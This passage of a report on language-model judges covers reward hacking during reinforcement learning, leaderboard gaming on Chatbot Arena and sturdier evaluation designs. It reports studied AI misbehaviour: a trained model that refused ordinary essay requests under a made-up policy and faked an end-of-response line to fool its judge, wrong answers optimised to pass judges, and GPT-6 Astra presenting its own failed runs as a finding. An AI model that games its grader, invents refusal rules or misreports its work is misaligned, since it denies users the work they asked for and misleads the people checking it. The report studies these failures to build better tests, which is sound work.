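Haiku's success shows that a "stronger" judge has to mean one that is better at the task in question. A stronger judge in this sense usually helps, but it was not enough in any of these experiments.

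Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, with eight judges in 12 pairings. The judges saw no answer key and replied only yes or no. Average accuracy on new problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any pairing. The table covers the smaller model, which had 0.5 billion parameters and got 33 per cent of the problems right at the start.

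| Judge | Answers accepted at the start | Accepted after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |

The larger judge in each model family was fooled less, but size was a poor guide when comparing families. Wang measured how badly each judge was fooled on a scale from 0, where it accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, to 1, where it accepts them all. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters levelled off at 0.37, the Llama judge with 8 billion at 0.67, and the OLMo judge with 7 billion at 0.85. A judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones before training was a better guide to how badly it was fooled, with a correlation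 of −0.69.

The best of these judges still accepted some simple mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

Wang also trained both models with the answer key as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy under the Qwen 7B judge may therefore be due more to a short training run than to a bad judge, but a short run can't explain why its accuracy collapsed to 2 or 9 per cent under the weakest judges.

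Wang's results differ from Zhou's on whether errors that fool one judge also fool another. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge were hardly better than ordinary wrong answers at fooling a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly transferred. A second judge may therefore catch errors that exploit a very weak first one.

The models in both studies were small. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in AIME. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that, peaked at 72.6 per cent, and then fell while its reward kept rising.

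Training against a weak judge can therefore improve a stronger model, and stopping at the right moment would keep the benefit. But finding the peak required the answer key, and a developer who has an answer key has little need for a judge. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge further made the decline start sooner.

They also had the model play a second part, a critic that argues to the judge that the solution is wrong. This raised the peak to 74.7 per cent and kept accuracy near it for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its arguments kept getting longer and it won almost every dispute, apparently because the judge preferred longer texts.

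### From maths to open-ended chat

The figures from maths and code don't apply to chat, because nobody can count the wrong answers a judge accepts when there is no agreed right answer. Commit-first judging is also hard to apply to chat. A judge could write its own travel post about Hawaii before reading a chatbot's, but two good posts may differ. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

Goodhart's law seems to apply when a language model is the judge. In an early experiment, reported in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model repeatedly revised and graded essays, and its scores became inflated compared with those of human annotators who used the same criteria.

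Liu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on general chat prompts, using scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a proxy for true quality. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's eventually fell. The judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and using larger ones only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a marking scheme for each prompt improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but didn't prevent the fall.

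Judges that reasoned before marking did not solve the problem, although they appeared to because gpt-oss-120b's marks went up as well. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays, inserted a line to suggest that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned that request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and it used the same strategy in all of them.

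These refusals also earned high scores from a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing half of Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6 per cent, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). Anyone who had asked for the essay would have noticed the failure at once. The same training produced lower scores for the other two models that Liu and colleagues started with, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

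A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict the results of training against that judge. Two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Only one of them had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and only the models trained against that judge eventually got high marks from gpt-oss-120b.

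Medical and scientific advice falls between maths and chat, because parts of an answer can be checked. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria, and the judge decided which of them the answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited against the verdicts of three leading models.

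With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits in medicine that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges' most common error was giving credit when an answer covered only one of two things that a criterion required.

Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three leading models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of medical questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the marks in the rubrics were for including something, and only 9 per cent were for getting facts right or leaving things out, so the training pushed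 the model to say more.

The verdicts without rubrics also came from language models. Several recent judges mark long answers down, so some of the preference for the original model may be due to its shorter answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, which matter in medical advice regardless of length.

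## How public leaderboards reward selection and tuning

A developer that publishes the best-scoring of many versions is optimising for the judge, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Public rankings encourage this because companies use them to choose models and researchers use them to claim records. If the developer knows the prompts and the judge in advance, as on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, it can also see which answers lost and adjust the next version.

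### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every developer submits only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse. A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks it could have included, and the top model probably did well partly because that sample happened to suit it.

The error in the top score can be estimated by drawing many smaller random sets of tasks from the benchmark and ranking the models on each one. The estimate is the average amount by which the winner's score on a smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark, scaled down to account for the full benchmark's larger size. In a check that ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the top score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average before correcting for the estimated error and by 0.73 after.

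Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, which both use a language model as the judge. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on seven of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that a model either passes or fails, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than this correction.

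Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce it. The correction assumes that the leaderboard shows every model tested. If developers tested other versions and discarded them, the winner's score is further from the truth than the correction suggests.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million match-ups and 243 models from Chatbot Arena, where the judges are people. They found that some developers tested unreleased models on the site under code names, then published a score only for the version they preferred. They counted 27 such models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from universities that were tested between January and March 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

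*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the benefit of testing several private variants indirectly, because the researchers couldn't see the private models' scores. In a simulation of model variants with an average rating of 1200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. By the best-of-n calculation, that implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between the variants' ratings. The site's operators, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Elsewhere, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

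Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, keeping the higher-rated of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

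LMArena itself estimated that picking the best of 50 tested models raised the rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank to zero as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce roughly the same gain. If each rating is based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, its standard error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, or slightly less if some votes are ties.

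The variants in the simulation could differ in strength, so much of the 50-point gain would presumably persist with new votes, because voters would go on preferring the chosen version. LMArena considers this lasting gain a benefit of testing because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena's voters, but if developers want correct answers, choosing among 20 versions by votes will also select for anything else voters like.

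Even 11 points can matter near the top of a leaderboard. The top ten models were within about 15 points of one another in the ranking for the first week of September 2026 (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). A model that leads another by 15 points wins about 52 per cent of their decided match-ups.

### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from Arena what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. LMArena replied that open models' share was 40.9 per cent and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Most of this disagreement is about labels, because the paper counts those models as open-weight and puts fully open-source models, with 8.9 per cent, in a separate category. The two categories total 38.6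 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

The data is useful partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training examples. They tested it on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the Arena-Hard judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the comparison model.

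| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that this experiment used a language model as the judge and 500 fixed prompts, with no human votes, so it doesn't show that the same training would double a model's success on Arena itself. But it is direct evidence for benchmarks that do use a language model as the judge. The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, and the researchers hadn't tried to find the best mixture. Some of the gain could still be real, because MMLU doesn't test whether a model gives useful answers to the kinds of requests Arena's users make.

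### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, advertised "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417. It ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it wasn't the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its match-ups. Its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, as Tech Edition reports in *Meta's plain Maverick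 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above it.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site had no rule against customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name but hadn't explained that the result didn't apply to the free model. Meta told reporters that the entry was a chat-optimised version it had experimented with.

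Voters may well have preferred the experimental version's answers, in which case its rating was a fair measure of their preference. But the rating was misleading for anyone who chose the downloadable model because of it. The fall from second to 32nd probably makes the difference between the two versions look larger than it was, since a modest change in rating can move a model many places when ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues had counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before the launch, but without those models' scores it is impossible to say how much selection contributed to the result.

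### The rules since 2025

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires a developer who wants a rating published at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

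A model that Arena's users tested anonymously before its release now carries a "preliminary" rating until enough new votes arrive. Arena introduced this rule in September 2025, broadening an earlier LMArena policy that applied a similar label only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes help correct for luck in the anonymous test, because they come after the developer has chosen which model to release. They can't correct for tuning to voters' tastes, since the new voters will mostly share those tastes.

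Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow developers to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Arena tells users who ask about code-named models that companies already test many variations privately, and that testing them on a public site gives ordinary people some influence over which one is released.

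Arena's finances have also become controversial. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. The money comes from selling model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. In March, AInauten's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* (2026) called this dependence on the companies Arena ranks an obvious conflict of interest. A conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone has altered a ranking, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check. But even if nobody has altered the rankings, developers could use the analyses to tune their next models to what voters like.

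### Unreliable votes

Hiding the models' names stops Arena's voters from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, but it doesn't ensure that they read the answers carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much careless voting could matter. They replaced some of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random votes and ranked the models again.

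When 10 per cent of the votes were random, two of the three models tracked moved five places. Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st. All three were some way below the top and together appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the votes, so their ratings were probably easier to disturb than a leading model's. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

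Careless votes are hard to filter out because conscientious people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and no time limit to rate answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement was at most 0.27 on every criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Dishonest votes did more damage than random ones. When 10 per cent of the votes went to a chosen model regardless of quality, all three models rose at least four places. The researchers also got automated votes past the live site's checks in October 2024, recording only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, which should remove some dishonest votes and some random ones.

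The order of the very top models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent of a set of Arena data, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker model, in one case Vicuna-13B. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit because the fit gives them such a low probability. The two versions of GPT-4 must already have been nearly tied, so this is a reason to distrust the claim that one model is first, but not the leaderboard as a whole.

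### When a language model is the judge

Careless voting is mostly a problem with human voters, but picking the best-scoring variant of a model is easier when the judge is a language model. A run of Arena-Hard costs about $25, so a developer could test 27 variants for less than $700 without anyone else knowing. Arena can see the private tests on its own site and collect new votes after a release. A benchmark with fixed prompts has neither check, and a model that happens to suit those prompts keeps its advantage for as long as people use them.

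Tuning to a model judge is also easier than tuning to human voters, because a developer can get as many verdicts from the judge as they can pay for, while a stable rating on Arena takes at least 1,000 votes from people. A judge can also have weaknesses that human voters don't share. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program returning the same irrelevant text to every prompt could reach an 86.5 per cent length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

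Problems with Arena's ranking can also affect judged benchmarks indirectly. Zhao and colleagues note that AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all cite their high correlation with that ranking as evidence that they work.

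## Test designs that are harder to game

A developer who knows a benchmark's prompts and judge can tune a model to suit them. A test is harder to game if it hides some of this information or gives the judge a more reliable basis for grading than its own impression. Most of these designs cost more than an automatic benchmark, mainly because they need people who know the subject.

### Held-out checks of correctness

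A held-out check is a test of correctness that neither the judge nor the optimised model sees. A model can't raise its score on this test by pleasing the judge. The test catches wrong answers that convince the judge, which became more common in Zhou's experiments after training on a judge's verdicts.

Checks can be faulty, so Gozel tested the hidden programming checks as well as the judge. Of 16 deliberately broken programs, 15 failed the checks. The other rearranged the list it was given, and the checks missed this because their test list was already in order. Gozel also tried to trace every check to a sentence in the task description and found two that tested for something that wasn't in the description. Neither affected the number of wrongly praised programs.

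A hidden check is useful only if some wrong program passes all the visible tests but fails the check. Twelve of Gozel's 13 hidden checks met this standard. On the interval task, the faulty programs passed every visible test, and only hidden inputs with a gap between the intervals exposed them. The experiment used about £27 of model time, so writing and vetting the checks is probably the main expense in a design like this.

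The winner's curse affects held-out checks too if developers use them to choose between versions. With 500 hidden questions and 20 equally good versions that each get about 60 per cent right, the best score will be up to about 4 points too high. The developer should choose the version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

A correct answer can also come with poor reasoning. Experts reviewed 720 responses for *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply rules and justify their decisions. The final answer was correct in 576 responses, but only 340 of the 720 had a complete justification. At least 236 responses with incomplete justifications would therefore have received full credit if graded only against an answer key.

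### Reference answers written by experts

Giving the judge a reference answer helps with questions it can't reliably answer itself. Gozel found that 13 of the 24 relevant default configurations in popular evaluation frameworks already include one in the prompt.

Who wrote the reference matters a great deal. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a weak judge (e.g. Qwen 2.5 7B) with good references could agree with human annotators better than a strong judge (e.g. GPT-4o) with references written by a model. Their released data includes human correctness labels for answers to business and finance questions, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in another company differ.

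If a model wrote the reference for the jacket question and got £96, a judge that followed it would consistently reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one. GPT-4's own references did help it in the 2023 maths test, presumably because it could solve most of those problems. A reference written by an expert is most useful on questions that models are likely to get wrong.

Reference answers written by experts are expensive, and they suit questions with one right answer better than open-ended requests, such as writing a travel post. A judge might also reward an answer for resembling the reference in wording or layout. If a model wrote the reference, this could favour other models that imitate its style.

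### Testing the judge before using it

A developer can test a judge on answers whose quality is already known. JudgeBench, which the audit of 21 judges used, provides such answers for general tasks. It still separates weak judges from strong ones, but the best judge scored 96 per cent, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

Specialised subjects need their own tests. *GreekBarBench* (2025) uses questions from Greek bar exams. Two licensed lawyers marked five models' answers to 87 of them, scoring each answer out of ten on its use of the facts, the articles of law it cited, and its analysis, for a total of 1,305 marks. The lawyers' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.74, so anyone testing a language model as a judge on these answers knows roughly how well a second lawyer would do.

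Some judges fail this kind of test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Another model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the official examining committee. The judges in that study are now old, but a developer relying on one would not have known about the discrepancy without the committee's grades.

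*BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of help with legal briefs, offers contrary evidence. Reviewers scored the quality of ratings by a language-model judge and by human assessors. For summaries of arguments, the judge's ratings received an average score of 4.6, while the averages for individual human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. However, the judge also wrote a justification for each rating, and a well-written justification may have made its ratings look better, as GPT-4's explanations may have done with the MT-Bench experts.

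*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may no longer be reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases.

A judge that passes a general test may still miss the mistakes of the model under evaluation. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In tests by the data company Toloka, reported in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, when two models from different labs both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. The most relevant test is therefore to collect wrong answers from the model being evaluated and count how many the judge accepts. Gozel's inexpensive check, asking the judge to solve the tasks itself,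 is a sensible first step.

### Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria

A rubric replaces the broad question of how good an answer is with several narrower ones. For the jacket question, an expert might ask whether the answer gives £100, whether it explains that £80 is 80 per cent of the old price, and whether it avoids adding 20 per cent to £80. The friendly £96 answer fails all three checks, and its tips about fake sales earn no points.

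*FrontierFinance* (2026) uses rubrics defined by finance experts for 25 financial modelling tasks. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the relevant parts of the rubric one category at a time and has tools for reading spreadsheets and looking up company filings. For comparison, the researchers ran a version of the judge with only a rough 0–100 guideline from someone without financial expertise.

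Human experts also graded some of the work. On a task about Cisco's purchase of Splunk, they gave a human professional 77.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 72.9 and GPT-5.4 69.9. The professional took 20 hours and the models less than 45 minutes. Without the professional's score for comparison, 73 per cent would look mediocre, so evaluators should try a rubric on good human work before interpreting a model's score.

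How a test combines its marks also matters. AA-Briefcase, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, sets projects that require a model to work through thousands of emails, messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. A model with an 84 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all 20 only 3 per cent of the time, because 0.84<sup>20</sup> is 0.03. The average share of criteria met is fine for tracking progress, but someone who needs finished work should look at the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion.

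Rubrics make a judge's reasoning easier to inspect, but a judge can still apply them inconsistently. In *RGDT-Bench*, automatic labels for whether a justification was complete matched the experts' labels on 87 per cent of the 720 responses, with a kappa of 0.74. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a judge to find communication skills in job adverts. Under the prompt's rules, a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advert elaborated on it or gave other evidence, but the judge did not always apply this rule consistently. The study recommends having people review the cases the judge flags as borderline.

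*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that after a vague rubric was rewritten more clearly, five judges agreed more with one another but no more with the human annotators. The test used three datasets that came with human labels and the original instructions to annotators. Claude Opus 5.5 did the rewriting without access to the labels. The clearer wording may have settled ambiguities differently from the way the human annotators had.

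### Rubrics that credit failed work

Judges of agents make an especially harmful mistake when they pass work that only sounds finished. An agent might check a customer's identity, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking that never went through. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that these false passes matter more than a judge's overall agreement, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually leads only to another attempt.

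Researchers had a program repeatedly revise a rubric's text, using records of agents' work for which the true outcome was known. For simulated customer service tasks, software determines the true outcome by inspecting the final database. The researchers then froze the rubric and tested it on records of new tasks. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

The false-pass rate fell from 17.3 per cent (nine of 52 cases) with a general hand-written rubric to 11.5 per cent (six cases) with the new one. That is a fall of a third, or three cases, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as often. Overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly (p = 0.248). On a second benchmark, about online shopping, the new rubric ranked the agents' results slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones.

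This is weak evidence for the new rubric, but the test is good. A developer with a few dozen failed attempts can count how many of them a rubric passes. The rubric also has to penalise false claims, which Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics seldom did.

### Prompts hard enough to separate models

Easy questions make two models look closer in ability than they are, as they did in the Vicuna evaluation. Questions that neither model can answer don't help separate them either.

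Making questions harder helps only up to a point. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on tasks from more than 50 industries. Every agent scored zero on the hardest tier, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), so that tier couldn't distinguish between them. Questions also have to get harder as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dropped a chart-making task from its evaluation once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

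Harder prompts are also harder for a language model to grade. A prompt that separates two models may be too hard for the judge, which then has to grade the answers on how convincing they look. Hard prompts therefore work best with an answer key, an expert's reference answer or human graders. They may also differ from what users usually ask, so a test made only of hard prompts is a poor measure of performance in everyday use.

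### Private and renewed prompts

Keeping the prompts private prevents developers from training on them or adjusting a model after seeing which answers lost. GDPval is a public benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and evaluating models, wrote a private extension of it and published models' scores on both.

| Model | Public tasks | Private extension | Difference |
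|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 ranked last of these five models on the public tasks, about six points behind the next model, and first on the private ones. Tuning to the public tasks could explain why the other four models' scores fell more, but so could a difference in what the two sets test. The new tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are needed.

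New questions can also be easier than the old ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of models on Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old video game, and on a sequel released this year that the models know less about. At each game's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of runs of the old game and 35 per cent of runs of the new one, but the new game's hardest setting is easier. To separate difficulty from familiarity, a developer needs some models that can't have seen either set of questions, or people who attempt both sets.

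Outsiders can't check private prompts for errors, and testing a model through its maker's online service sends the prompts to that company. Replacing the prompts regularly limits the damage from leaks but makes scores from different months harder to compare. Keeping prompts private also doesn't reduce a judge's bias toward long answers, which affects new prompts as much as old ones.

### Answers matched for length and style

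The easiest way to counter a judge's bias toward longer answers is to tell it to ignore length. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical prompt, which tells the judge to be as objective as possible and not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. There is little reason to rely on this, because judges in earlier tests still showed position bias and reacted to padding after similar instructions.

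Matching the answers is more reliable. The evaluator can ask both models for 150 to 200 words of plain text, then discard or rerun any answers outside that range. This is better than matching finished answers afterwards, which left very few usable pairs in the medical evaluation described earlier. But the limit changes the task. It may hurt a model that needs space to work through a problem, and users of the normal product won't see answers like these. It makes sense to run the comparison both with and without the limit, since a large change in the win rate is informative.

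Another option is to score presentation separately. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail checks for whether a model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The judge compares pairs of submissions for analytical quality, then for professional presentation. An attractive report with the wrong conclusion can win on presentation but still fail the checks. The judge must still decide which submission is more thorough when comparing analytical quality, so that comparison could favour longer submissions.

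### Epoch AI's comparison on its own work

Epoch AI combines several of these designs in a test on tasks its staff do in their jobs. The test grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a task counted as completed only if the result was good enough for Ho to want to use it.

The larger version, published in October 2026, had 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and one attempt, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the rubric items. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. They stress that 65 per cent is still a failure, because Epoch would have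 rejected or revised all of this work if it had come from an employee, and because the models may have met mainly the easier items.

Graders need to know the subject, as one mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up might well have credited it with an interesting result.

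In November, Epoch tested newer models in the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports an average of 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so the test could have missed much of what it found if models had been the judges instead of people.

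The 17-point gap doesn't show that the index is wrong. With 11 tasks, as in October, an average difference of 17 points is 187 points in total, and two or three tasks could account for most of it. The tasks also come from a single organisation with its own house style. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, another new benchmark, whose 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. Which of the two models is better therefore depends on the work.

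Human grading against a professional standard can also produce much lower scores than other methods. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but scored 78.6 per cent on GDPval's public tasks. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since the Remote Labor Index includes animation and architecture, but its strict pass mark probably contributes too.

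### A worked protocol for a small chat model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model on a frontier model's answers to personal tax questions, and wants to tell customers that the small model answers such questions as well as the frontier model does. It could test the claim as follows.

1. Before any grading, the company writes down what parity means and what would count against it. Here, parity requires the small model's accuracy on held-out questions to be no more than 3 points below the frontier model's. A good win rate can't make up for a larger deficit.
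2. Two tax advisers who had no part in the training write 400 questions with one right answer, and 200 open questions with a rubric for each. They try the questions out on other models and replace those that are too easy or too hard to be informative. Using either of the models under test for this would bias the selection.
3. The company picks its final version using different questions, then runs the test once.
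4. The small model, the frontier model and the small model's original version, before fine-tuning, answer every question. They answer the open questions once freely and once in 150 to 200 words of plain text.
5. An adviser who doesn't know which model wrote which answer checks the 400 answers against the key. No language model takes part in this step.
6. A judge from an unrelated model family compares the open answers in both orders, using the rubrics. The company has already tested this judge on wrong answers from the small model, and the advisers grade a sample of the same pairs themselves.

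The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Original small model | Fine-tuned small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the frontier model, free answers | 12% | 47% | 50% |
| Win rate, matched length and format | 11% | 36% | 50% |
| Correct on held-out questions | 51% | 55% | 82% |

Fine-tuning closed 35 points of a 38-point gap (92 per cent) when free answers were judged, but only 4 points of a 31-point gap (13 per cent) on the held-out questions. Matching the answers in length and formatting lowered the small model's win rate by 11 points. This suggests that length and formatting had helped it, though the word limit may also have made its answers worse.

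The small model's 27-point deficit in accuracy is the evidence against parity. It is far too large to be chance on 400 questions, and it would refute the claim even if the small model had won most of the comparisons. The original model's scores make the cause easier to see, because fine-tuning changed how well the answers did with the judge much more than how often they were right.

If the fine-tuned model had scored 80 per cent, the claim would have passed this test, but 400 questions are probably too few to establish that the true deficit is under 3 points. The company would also need the advisers' grades on the open questions to support the claim before it said anything about advice in general.

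## Correcting judged scores with a small human-labelled sample

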